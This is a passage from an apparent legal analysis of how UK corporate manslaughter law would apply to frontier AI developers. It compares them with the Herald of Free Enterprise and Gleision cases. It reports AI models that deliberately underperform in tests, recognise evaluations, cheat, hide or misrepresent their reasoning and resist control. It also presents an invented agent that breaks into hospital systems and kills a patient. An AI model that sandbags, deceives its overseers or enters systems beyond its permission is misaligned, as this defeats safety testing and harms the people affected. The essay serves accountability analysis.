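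Managers on shore had received warnings. Another of the company's ferries had sailed with its doors open in 1983, also because an assistant bosun had fallen asleep. In 1985, a captain asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. One manager asked in reply whether captains needed a light to tell them if the storekeeper was "awake and sober". The company fitted the lights to its other ships within days of the disaster. Captains had also complained that ferries were carrying too many passengers, and the company had rejected a request for a more powerful ballast pump because it would cost £25,000. Sheen concluded that the directors had not understood their responsibility for safety, and that the whole company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness".

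### Why the P&O trial collapsed

Prosecutors charged the ferry's operator, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), and seven individuals with manslaughter. Mr Justice Turner ruled that a company could in principle commit the crime. But in October 1990 he directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals, and prosecutors dropped the case against the other two.

Besides the identification doctrine, the prosecution's other obstacle was the evidence about risk. The law at the time required prosecutors to show that the danger of sailing with open doors would have been obvious to a careful person in the managers' position. Witnesses from the ferry trade, including people with experience of other operators, said it had not seemed obvious to them.

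That evidence sounds strange now, because closing the doors seems like the first thing anyone would check. But ferries had made thousands of crossings without a disaster, and the people who worked on them every day had apparently stopped thinking about the doors.

The 2007 Act removes both obstacles. The Law Commission thought that on similar facts a jury could convict a company under its proposed offence, because the failure to devise a safe system could fall far below what was reasonable. Evidence from other operators would still help the defence argue that P&O had been no more careless than its competitors. The prosecution could answer that P&O knew about the 1983 incident and had rejected the warning lights.

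A jury would also have more rules to consult today. A minister told the House of Lords that the government had followed up Sheen's recommendations with the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and eight sets of regulations (Hansard, 1990). According to BTW Media, the new rules required ships to have indicators on the bridge, and crews to close the doors at the berth and report that they had done so. In 1993, the International Maritime Organization adopted the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which became compulsory for passenger ships in 1998. The code requires shipping companies to write down how they manage safety, give someone on shore direct access to top management, and let auditors check that the system works.

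An AI developer writes its own safety framework and is then supposed to follow it, as a shipping company does with the system the ISM Code requires. BTW Media cautions that rules and certificates do not prove a ferry is under proper control from day to day, and the same is true of a framework. But shipping got its code only after 193 people had died, whereas AI developers had frameworks before any disaster on that scale.

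### The Gleision mine

On 15 September 2011, seven men were trying to improve the ventilation in the Gleision mine, a small colliery near Pontardawe in the Swansea Valley, according to Capital FM's *Mine Manager Cleared Of Gleision Deaths*. After they set off an explosion at the coal face, about 650,000 gallons of water burst into the tunnels. Philip Hill, Charles Breslin, David Powell and Garry Jenkins drowned. The mine's manager, Malcolm Fyfield, was close to the blast but crawled out.

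Prosecutors charged Fyfield with gross negligence manslaughter and the mine's owner, MNS Mining, with corporate manslaughter. They alleged that he had mined into old flooded workings, contrary to safety regulations (CQMS, *MNS Mining Ltd charged following tragic death of four miners*), and had not adequately checked for water before ordering the blast (SHP, a health and safety magazine). They also said he should have known that the men were in a "cautionary zone" where there was water underground (IBTimes UK).

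The jury could judge these allegations against rules written after earlier accidents. In 1973, seven men had died at Lofthouse Colliery in Yorkshire when miners broke into old workings full of water. Regulations made in 1979 required mine managers to take precautions near disused workings. Owners had to keep accurate plans of their mines, public archives held maps of many abandoned ones, and government inspectors could explain what the law required. Jurors could check how far the coal face was from the old workings and ask what a careful manager would have done at that distance.

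Fyfield said he had inspected the old workings the night before and found no water. The judge told jurors to acquit both him and MNS unless the prosecution made them sure that he "did not inspect as he said he did". The three-month trial ended on 19 June 2014, when the jury found both not guilty. Jurors deliberated for one hour according to Coal Age, or two according to SHP. Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* (2017) counts 25 companies convicted by April 2017 and only two acquitted, one of them MNS.

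The main dispute was therefore about what Fyfield had done the night before, not whether a careful manager would have looked for water. In an AI trial, jurors might have to decide both what a careful developer would have checked and whether the defendant had checked it. Gleision is also a warning to prosecutors, because their case against the company would fail if jurors thought one man's account might be true.

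### Few companies to compare

A jury would have few frontier AI developers to compare, whereas thousands of firms repair roofs and Britain once had hundreds of coal mines. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists only five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Adding xAI and the leading Chinese developers brings the number a jury could usefully compare to perhaps a dozen.

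There are so few frontier developers that one company's change of policy can alter what counts as normal practice. Independent experts are also hard to find. Most people who know how a frontier company tests its models have worked for one, and many own shares in their former employer or now work for a competitor.

Having more companies to compare, however, does not always make the judgement more reliable. In the P&O trial, the prosecution had the whole ferry industry to draw on, but its witnesses had overlooked the same danger. Jurors can also recognise a clear failure without an industry average. They could compare a developer's conduct with its own earlier conduct, for example if it gave testers much less time with a new model than with a less capable predecessor.

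Comparisons matter more when the question is technical. A safety management expert from another industry could not say how hard testers should try to draw out a model's hidden abilities. If only people from a few competing companies could answer, jurors would have good reason to be cautious about convicting on that point alone.

### Dangers that have not yet happened

The rules on flooded mine workings came from accidents that killed miners. Nobody has comparable experience of the worst dangers that safety frameworks cover, such as an AI-designed epidemic or a model that escapes its developer's control and causes mass deaths, so developers have to estimate these risks by argument.

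Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of such an argument. The company's case about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. Several are judgements of probability, for example that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because of uncertainty. Jurors could follow this reasoning, but they would have no accident statistics to check it against.

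This problem is smaller for the deaths a court is most likely to consider first. Lawsuits already allege that chatbots contributed to suicides and gave dangerous medical advice, so developers cannot call those dangers speculative. Near misses also count as evidence. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR investigated their behaviour, and other developers could learn from the incident before a similar one killed someone.

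Negligence law also does not let people ignore a danger just because it is improbable. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), a ship's crew let oil leak into Sydney harbour, and it caught fire although oil floating on water is hard to ignite. The Privy Council held those responsible for the ship liable because a reasonable engineer would not have ignored even a small risk that was easy to avoid. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), an employer should have given goggles to a garage worker with only one good eye, because an accident that would half-blind someone else could blind him completely. The cases suggest that a developer should take more care when a possible harm is very serious, even if nobody can say exactly how likely it is.

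But these cases concern ordinary negligence, and both involved simple, cheap precautions. They do not support the argument that omitting any precaution is a gross breach because a model might kill millions of people. The prosecution would still have to identify a precaution the developer could have taken and show that omitting it was clearly unreasonable. A company that had thought carefully about an unprecedented danger and underestimated it would usually have a good defence, but one that had never considered the danger, despite specific warnings from its own staff, would be much easier to convict.

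### Hindsight and new knowledge

Once someone has died, the danger tends to look more obvious than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) showed this with an experiment about whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of the participants who decided beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Most participants who learned that a flood had happened thought the city negligent for not paying. Warning people about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

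English courts addressed the same problem in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In 1947, two men were paralysed after being given spinal anaesthetic for minor operations. The hospital had kept the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too small to see. The medical profession did not generally know at the time that this could happen. The Court of Appeal held that the hospital and the anaesthetist were not negligent, and Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles".

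A developer would rely on *Roe* if a model caused a death in a way nobody had anticipated. If two ordinary instructions combined to produce a fatal answer, and no careful tester would have tried them together, the developer should be acquitted even if everyone tests for that combination a year later.

But *Roe* protects a company only until the danger becomes known. Denning added that a hospital that continued to store ampoules this way after the warning could be negligent. In *Stokes v GKN*, an employer failed to act on a known danger. A man whose work involved leaning over oily machines died of cancer of the scrotum. The company's medical officer knew that oil could cause the disease, but the company did not warn the workers properly or offer regular examinations. The court held the company liable because an employer must keep up with new knowledge and act on it without undue delay.

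Frontier developers learn about new dangers much faster than factories did in the 1960s. They read one another's safety reports, employ specialist researchers and receive results from outside testers. No company could investigate every claim in every new paper, and many of those claims turn out to be wrong. But if a government institute reported that a model could disable hospital equipment, a large developer that left the report unread for six months would be in a worse position than the employer in *Stokes*, whose doctor at least knew about the danger.

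The developer's records would also help protect it against hindsight. Messages and test results from the week of a release show what staff believed before anyone knew the outcome. A judge could tell jurors to begin with those documents and put aside what researchers discovered later. The experiment suggests that a warning alone would not be enough, so the parties should present the evidence in the order the company received it.

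### Standards that change within months

An AI company's methods can go out of date between a model's release and the first police interview. In the months between its two 2026 risk reports, Anthropic changed its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Over the same period, models began to score so highly on its best task-based tests of research ability that the results no longer measure how much more capable a new model is. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic was less confident than before in its conclusion that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress.

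METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded in May that the part of the earlier February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

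An expert at a trial several years later would have to say what was reasonable in a particular month, and the answer might differ between February and August, even for the same company. A mining expert at the Gleision trial could rely on regulations that were more than thirty years old.

Although AI benchmarks change quickly, the standards that matter most for management failure change slowly. A ferry operator needed to know that the doors were closed long before anyone fitted indicator lights, and a developer needs to know that its safeguards are switched on regardless of which benchmark is popular. Rapid change can also make a failure clearer. Once a company knows that a test is saturated, continuing to treat a pass as reassuring would be hard to defend.

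Changes in technical methods would still be a problem when the case depended on a particular method. If researchers had published a better test three weeks before the release, jurors might reasonably disagree about whether the company should have postponed the launch to use it. Taking a few weeks to adopt a new test would rarely fall far below the standard, but taking a year might.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

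A light on a ferry's bridge can show whether the doors are closed. A capability evaluation is less conclusive, because it shows only what a model did during the test. Testers may have too little time, give poor instructions or leave out a tool that a determined user would add. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. In the worst case, it may deliberately perform badly to conceal an ability.

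Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists several of these possibilities among its limitations. Models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their behaviour may change suddenly as they become larger. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. PulseAugur, which publishes machine-written news summaries, says METR judged the risk low but worried that evaluation awareness could weaken the tests behind that judgement. peralice's experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 showed that this effect can be large.

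Researchers have some ways to check for concealment. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to read the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced during tests. This helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of cheating. METR's confidence depended partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model. METR warned that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

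A developer that knows its tests can miss some of a model's abilities should leave a margin for error and should not release it on the strength of one good result. Miners take similar care because old mine plans may be wrong. They leave a barrier of coal around disused workings or drill ahead to look for water. A developer might release the model to a small group of customers first, or keep safeguards against a danger that the tests did not find. A company that told its board "the model cannot do this" when its testers had written "we did not see it do this" would have ignored a limitation it knew about.

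Some failures involve none of these scientific difficulties. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had not noticed a gap in one of its filters for eleven months. The Next Web reports that the filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million chats with contractors. The comparison with the *Herald* is limited, since contractors are not the general public and Anthropic itself disclosed the gap. But jurors would easily understand that a company should check whether its safeguards are working and not wait for somebody to report a fault. If such a gap contributed to a death, the trial would probably concentrate on who was supposed to check the filter and why nobody did.

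A company may test a model competently and the model may still conceal an ability. Convicting the company would then usually be wrong, because it had taken reasonable precautions. But it would be hard to distinguish from a careless company, since both would have a clean test result. An expert would have to examine how the testers worked to explain why the result was clean.

### Evidence that only the developer holds

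After the *Herald* capsized, investigators could salvage the ship and examine its doors. But most of the evidence about a model belongs to the developer that trained it, so even an outside evaluator may depend largely on what the developer provides.

METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication. METR could not have discovered much that Anthropic did not know or did not want to share, though its assessment may still have been right.

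METR later had far greater access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research, because faster progress could bring dangerous abilities before anyone had developed safeguards. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

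Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw much less evidence than METR did. METR says it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

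That explanation is reasonable, since publishing a method for faster AI research could make the industry more dangerous as well as cost Anthropic money. But the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, as METR itself recognised. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing.

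A developer's private evidence can differ from its public account in ways that would interest a prosecutor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the version that METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, so the difference does not prove that Anthropic misled anyone. If a similar difference concerned a risk to life, however, jurors would want to know who had chosen the wording and what the board had read.

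Secrecy is a smaller obstacle in a criminal investigation than in a voluntary review. British police can ask a court for a search warrant, and health and safety inspectors can require a company to produce documents. A judge can protect trade secrets without keeping them from the jury. Anthropic's reason for redacting a public report would not entitle it to withhold the evidence from a court. However, if the records were in California, British investigators would need help from the American authorities, which could take a long time.

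Investigators would also find unusually full records, because developers do much of their work in writing, on systems that log who changed the code, when a test ran and what it found. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft risk report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Claude began by pointing out its own conflict of interest, and its answer can't be treated as independent, but the exercise shows how quickly an investigator with similar access might search a developer's files.

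The jury at the Gleision trial had to decide whether to believe one man's account of an underground inspection. If a developer said it had tested a model for a particular danger, investigators could look for the results and a record of the computing time used. Finding neither would be strong evidence that the test never happened, provided the company normally kept such records and had not deleted them.

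The problem is much harder to solve before a death. A regulator without the power to demand records would be in METR's position and could learn only what the company agreed to show it. A bereaved family deciding whether to complain to the police would know even less.

### Disagreement about the size of the risk

Specialists can also disagree when they have good evidence. Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from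 the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. So even a numerical threshold allowed several different answers within three months.

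Some of this disagreement comes from the measurements. Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, but other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

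Mowshowitz thinks that if AI soon begins to improve itself without much human help, it would probably kill everyone. METR's judgement that the July models posed a low risk does not directly contradict this, because it concerned the models that existed then and not their successors. A jury would likewise be considering one product and one death. It could leave questions about the future of AI to others, and should be wary of an expert whose opinion about a release depended mostly on predictions about later models.

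Experts who disagree about the probability of a disaster may still agree on a precaution. One might put the chance of serious misuse at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, but both could think that a developer should check whether its filters are switched on. The "far below" test concentrates on failures like omitting that check, which hardly anyone would defend, and gives developers considerable freedom where informed people disagree.

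Opinions inside the company may matter more than those of outside experts. The Crown Prosecution Service says that reckless conduct, especially by senior managers, would be strong evidence of a gross breach. If a developer's managers approved a release that they believed was likely to kill people, they could not excuse themselves by later finding an outside expert who doubted the danger. But if they had listened to staff who disagreed and honestly concluded that the danger was small, the disagreement would help their defence.

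The hardest disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. In mining, Parliament and the inspectorate have had generations to decide what precautions miners need when digging near old workings. Nobody with similar authority in Britain has decided what chance of a disaster a developer may accept in return for a useful product. Two juries could agree about everything a company knew and did, accept the same estimate of the danger, and still disagree about whether releasing the product was reasonable. Better tests or fuller records would not settle that question, and a regulator applying the same standard would have to answer it too.

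## Linking the failure to senior management

Even if jurors find that a company committed a gross breach, they can convict it only if the way senior management ran its activities was a substantial element in the breach. Parliament added this requirement so that organisations would not be liable for failures that happened only at a junior level. In a small firm, the owner may have personally sent a worker onto an unsafe roof. At a frontier developer, many teams work on a model before release, and senior managers may know little about the part that went wrong.

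### Who counts as senior management

Section 1(4)(c) of the 2007 Act defines senior management as the people who play significant roles in either of two activities:

- deciding how the organisation, or a substantial part of its work, should be run;
- running the organisation, or a substantial part of its work, in practice.

A chief executive who sets the launch schedule fits the first description, and a manager who runs the testing programme may fit the second. The definition covers more junior managers than the identification doctrine did. The Act's Explanatory Notes include people in strategic or regulatory compliance roles, so a head of safety policy could count as senior management without authority over any engineers.

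The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider the organisation's size, its tiers of management, the range of its activities and individual job descriptions. Job descriptions would be more useful than titles at some AI companies, where researchers with very different responsibilities are all called "member of technical staff".

The Act does not define a "substantial part" of an organisation's activities, and Clyde & Co's *One way or another* (2026) points out that official explanations differ. The notes to the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which uses the same definition, focus on an activity's importance to the organisation. The Crown Prosecution Service's example is a regional manager whose region makes up a substantial part of the business, which suggests a test of size. A team that tests for dangerous capabilities might make up only a small fraction of a developer's staff,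 so its head might fail a test of size. But if the company cannot release a model without the team's results, the team's work is plainly important. Importance seems the better test, because a test of size would let a company keep its head of safety outside the definition by keeping the department small.

### Adding failings together

The Crown Prosecution Service takes "substantial" to mean more than trivial but less than total. Senior managers' contribution to the failure need only meet that standard, provided the failure as a whole was gross. If their own failings also had to be gross, prosecutors would again face something like the identification doctrine.

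Suppose a vice-president halves the time for testing a model. The head of evaluations drops the slowest test to meet the new date and tells nobody, and an engineer forgets to switch a filter back on after a trial. Jurors might think each of these acts forgivable but decide that together they left the company with no working check on a danger it knew about. The jury could convict if the vice-president and the head of evaluations were senior managers whose decisions contributed substantially to that result. If the managers had organised the work properly and only the engineer was at fault, the jury would have to acquit.

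The Crown Prosecution Service, citing the Maidstone hospital case, says that a one-off failure may not be enough and that systemic failings are likely to be more relevant. A release decision usually depends on arrangements that have existed for months, such as the testing budget, the usual deadlines and the rules on who may object. Because a developer could argue that the decision itself is a single event, prosecutors would probably do better to concentrate on those arrangements than on the meeting where managers approved the launch.

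The link to senior management can be hard to prove, and Bennett and Alghrani blame this difficulty for the trust's acquittal in the North East London case. Health and safety law does not require proof of such a link. In *British Steel* (1995), the court held that a company could not escape liability by showing that its senior staff had taken steps to ensure safety, if people at the operating level had not done everything reasonably practicable.

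### Who approves a release

The largest developers have published some of their rules on who approves a release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI said in September 2024 that executives would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a launch.

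Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether to go ahead. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision, the report on the model's capabilities and any feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help to choose the board. They did not need either body's consent. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so a prosecutor would need the version in force on the day of the release.

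Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was less specific. If a model had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, an "appropriate corporate governance body" had to approve the safety case before general release. The framework gave several internal councils as examples but named no individual. Investigators would have to find out which council met, who attended and what they read.

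These arrangements should help a prosecutor because they put the decision near the top of the company and create a record of it. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman publicly explaining the company's approach. On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra had reached the "critical" threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it planned a broad release but would at first limit the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. If one of those abilities later contributed to a death, OpenAI could hardly argue that senior management had nothing to do with the decision.

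But evidence that senior managers took part does not prove that they were at fault. The same records might show that they asked difficult questions, delayed the launch and added safeguards, which would help the defence.

Internal deployment may leave a less useful record. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Use of such a model can spread from team to team, so investigators might find no single decision to examine.

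### Faults in research and in work done by AI

A fault may also begin with staff well below the executives who approve a release. If researchers design a test badly and report that the model is safe, the executives may approve it in good faith. The prosecution would then have to show that senior managers had organised the research badly, for example by giving the team too few staff or by having nobody check its most important results. If they had organised it well, the mistake would look more like the engineer's slip.

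Developers increasingly use AI systems to write code, run tests and read the results. If an AI system wrote a faulty test and another AI system approved it, the jury might not be able to identify an employee who made a mistake. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, argues that rules which attribute a person's fault to a company will become harder to apply as people do less of the work. Petrin would prefer courts to ask whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard of care.

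The 2007 Act already comes close to this, because jurors judge the organisation's conduct as a whole. The senior management requirement makes the conduct of individuals relevant again, but it does not require a human mistake at the point where the test went wrong. Jurors could ask who decided to let AI systems check each other's work, what evidence that person had that the systems were reliable, and whether a human ever looked at a sample. Deciding to automate testing across the company would very probably count as deciding how to organise a substantial part of its activities.

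The prosecution would have more difficulty if one team had automated its checks without telling anyone, because senior managers might say they had no reason to suspect it. That would be a good answer if they had clear rules that the team broke, but a poor one if they had pressed every team to automate and never asked how.

Petrin thinks cases where nobody is accountable will be rare, because harm can generally be traced to a corporate failure in something like design, testing or supervision. This argument is more convincing for civil liability than for corporate manslaughter. A claimant may need to show only that the company supervised its systems carelessly, whereas a prosecutor must also show that the failure was gross and that senior management had a substantial part in it.

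### Warnings from staff

Warnings from employees can show what senior managers knew. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden or misrepresented their reasoning. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

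An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

The report would be weak evidence in a trial about a particular death. Its sources are anonymous, and their fears concern powerful models in general. A court would probably give those fears as little weight as the insurers' warnings in *Lion Steel*. Prosecutors would need the messages behind the report, especially any that described the danger that later killed someone, and would need to show who received them. An unanswered message to the head of testing is much better evidence against senior management than a complaint between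 two engineers.

Employees disagree about how much their superiors worry. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher named Marks, who said in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the decision to keep building. If Marks is right, a prosecutor could argue that senior managers understood the danger and went ahead anyway. If the executives had instead lost touch, as some employees told Mills, the prosecutor could ask why the warnings never reached them. A company can be at fault either way, but knowingly ignoring a serious danger is usually worse.

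The defence could reply that investigators will find a warning in any large company after a disaster. *Corporate Crime And The Senior Manager Test* (McNeill, 2025) argues that hindsight will almost inevitably turn up missed red flags and controls that did not work. It cites Airbus, which paid €991 million in Britain to settle a bribery case despite having an award-winning compliance programme. The objection is especially strong for AI companies, where staff argue constantly about risk and some of their predictions contradict each other. Jurors should therefore ask how the company dealt with warnings in general. A manager who investigated a warning and reasonably rejected it is in a much better position than one who never read it.

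### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees are more likely to put a warning in writing if the company cannot punish them for it. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that the information they disclose shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The employer may not dismiss or penalise them for it, and a confidentiality agreement cannot remove this protection. The conditions are stricter for a worker who goes to a journalist than for one who tells the employer or an official regulator.

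Many of the people who test frontier models work in California, where SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of that law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to someone in the company with power to investigate. The law does not protect disclosures to the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could help a prosecutor, because directors who should have received a report would find it harder to claim that nobody told them.

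SB 53's whistleblower protections leave a gap for the deaths that are likely to reach court first. The law's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a chatbot's poor response to a suicidal user, so an employee who reported the problem might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct.

### Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026

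Section 250 gives prosecutors another way to link a death to a company. It makes an organisation guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within their authority. Parliament was responding partly to a 2018 ruling that Barclays' chief executive and finance director were not the bank's "directing mind" for a disputed deal, because they lacked full authority to make it. Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026) describes the Law Commission's concern that the old rule rewarded companies with complex structures and uninvolved boards. Under section 250, an AI executive who needed the board's approval for a launch could still be a senior manager.

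Kingsley Napley suggests that prosecutors could rely on a senior manager's gross negligence manslaughter where corporate manslaughter would be hard to prove.

| | Corporate manslaughter under the 2007 Act | Gross negligence manslaughter through section 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose fault must the prosecution prove? | The organisation's, with senior management playing a substantial part | One senior manager's |
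| Can jurors combine several people's failings? | Yes | No, one manager must be guilty of the whole offence |
| Must there have been a serious and obvious risk of death? | No | Yes |
| Do good procedures protect the company? | Yes, if they were reasonable safeguards, because there was then no gross breach | No, if the manager is guilty |
| Must the Director of Public Prosecutions consent? | Yes | No |

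In the example of the rushed test and the missing filter, section 250 would probably not help, because nobody's conduct was gross by itself. Section 250 would be more useful if the head of evaluations had read a report that the model was giving users fatal medical advice and had approved the release without telling anyone. Travers Smith explains that the company need only have authorised the manager to do that type of act, not to commit the crime. Someone whose job included approving releases would therefore be acting within their authority even if they approved one with gross negligence.

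McNeill objects that section 250 makes a company guilty of somebody else's wrongdoing. A department head may have acted against the board's wishes, yet the company cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions. McNeill accepts that this matters little in practice, because a court would seldom find a company's procedures reasonable when a senior manager had broken the law. But the objection is still a strong reason not to use section 250 as a model for judging management failure. One reckless executive could make a carefully run developer guilty, and a badly run developer could avoid conviction because it had divided responsibility among enough people.

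Good procedures might still persuade prosecutors not to bring a case. Slaughter and May lists effective whistleblowing and escalation procedures among the factors that could make a prosecution contrary to the public interest. The firm also noted in May 2026 that prosecutors had brought no cases under an earlier version of the rule, which had covered economic crimes since December 2023. Lawyers at a Red Lion Chambers meeting in July did not expect many prosecutions, though some worried that campaigners might bring private ones.

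It is also uncertain whether section 250 can be used for manslaughter, because section 20 of the 2007 Act abolished the gross negligence offence for corporations. Prosecutors would point out that the 2026 Act is later and applies to any offence. A company could reply that Parliament left section 20 in place and would have said so if it had meant to revive the offence. It could also cite *Rimmington* (2005), in which the House of Lords said that prosecutors should ordinarily use a statutory offence where one covers the conduct.

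A foreign developer could also invoke section 250(2), under which an organisation is not liable if all the conduct took place outside the United Kingdom and the organisation would not have committed the offence by doing the same things itself. If executives in San Francisco approved a release that killed someone in Leeds, the company could argue that they acted entirely in America and that a corporation cannot commit gross negligence manslaughter by its own conduct. The 2007 Act avoids this dispute because it applies wherever the breach took place, provided the victim suffered the fatal harm in Britain.

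## The test applied to a release decision

In an invented case, a frontier developer called Calder is about to release an agent in November 2026 that carries out long computing jobs for businesses. Calder's safety framework lists 50 evaluations to finish before release. It has finished 30 when it learns that a rival will soon launch a similar agent. Calder's vice-president of products brings the release forward by three weeks to match.

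One finished evaluation tested a safeguard meant to keep the agent out of computer systems it has no permission to use. The safeguard failed in 40 of 1,000 trials, or 4%, although Calder's framework sets a limit of 0.5%. The 20 unfinished evaluations include those on how the agent behaves when its customer's network is linked to other organisations' networks. An engineer writes to the head of evaluations that the agent keeps getting into systems outside its task, and a safety researcher emails the vice-president to ask for a delay until the safeguard meets the limit, but neither gets a reply.

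Two weeks after the launch, a software contractor in Leeds gives the agent a routine job. Through the contractor's network, the agent gets into a hospital's systems without permission and disrupts the heart monitors on one ward. No alarm sounds when a patient's heart stops, and the patient dies.

### Duty and the expected standard

Calder supplied the agent as a service and the patient suffered the fatal harm in Britain, so the 2007 Act applies if Calder owed the patient a duty of care in negligence. Calder would argue that it had never dealt with the patient, and that a duty to everyone whose life depends on a networked computer would have no limits. The prosecution could reply that the duty covers a smaller group, the people served by organisations whose networks are linked to a customer's. Calder had already considered those organisations and the people they serve, because it expected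 some customers to have linked networks and had planned evaluations on them. The danger also came from Calder's own technology, which had entered systems without permission during its trials. A judge would probably find a duty, although the point would be new.

Jurors would then decide what a careful developer would have done in November 2026 with the knowledge Calder had. Most experts would expect such a developer to finish testing for the most serious foreseeable dangers and to investigate specific warnings. The 0.5% limit is also useful evidence, but its weight depends on where it came from. If Calder's previous agent had failed in 0.4% of trials, the limit was clearly achievable. The limit would be much weaker evidence of what a careful company could do if somebody had picked a round number before any testing.

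Calder also had choices short of abandoning the product. It could have kept the original date, repaired the safeguard, or launched early only for customers whose networks weren't connected to anyone else's. With the restricted launch, Calder would have lost some sales but still matched the rival's date.

### The size of the shortfall

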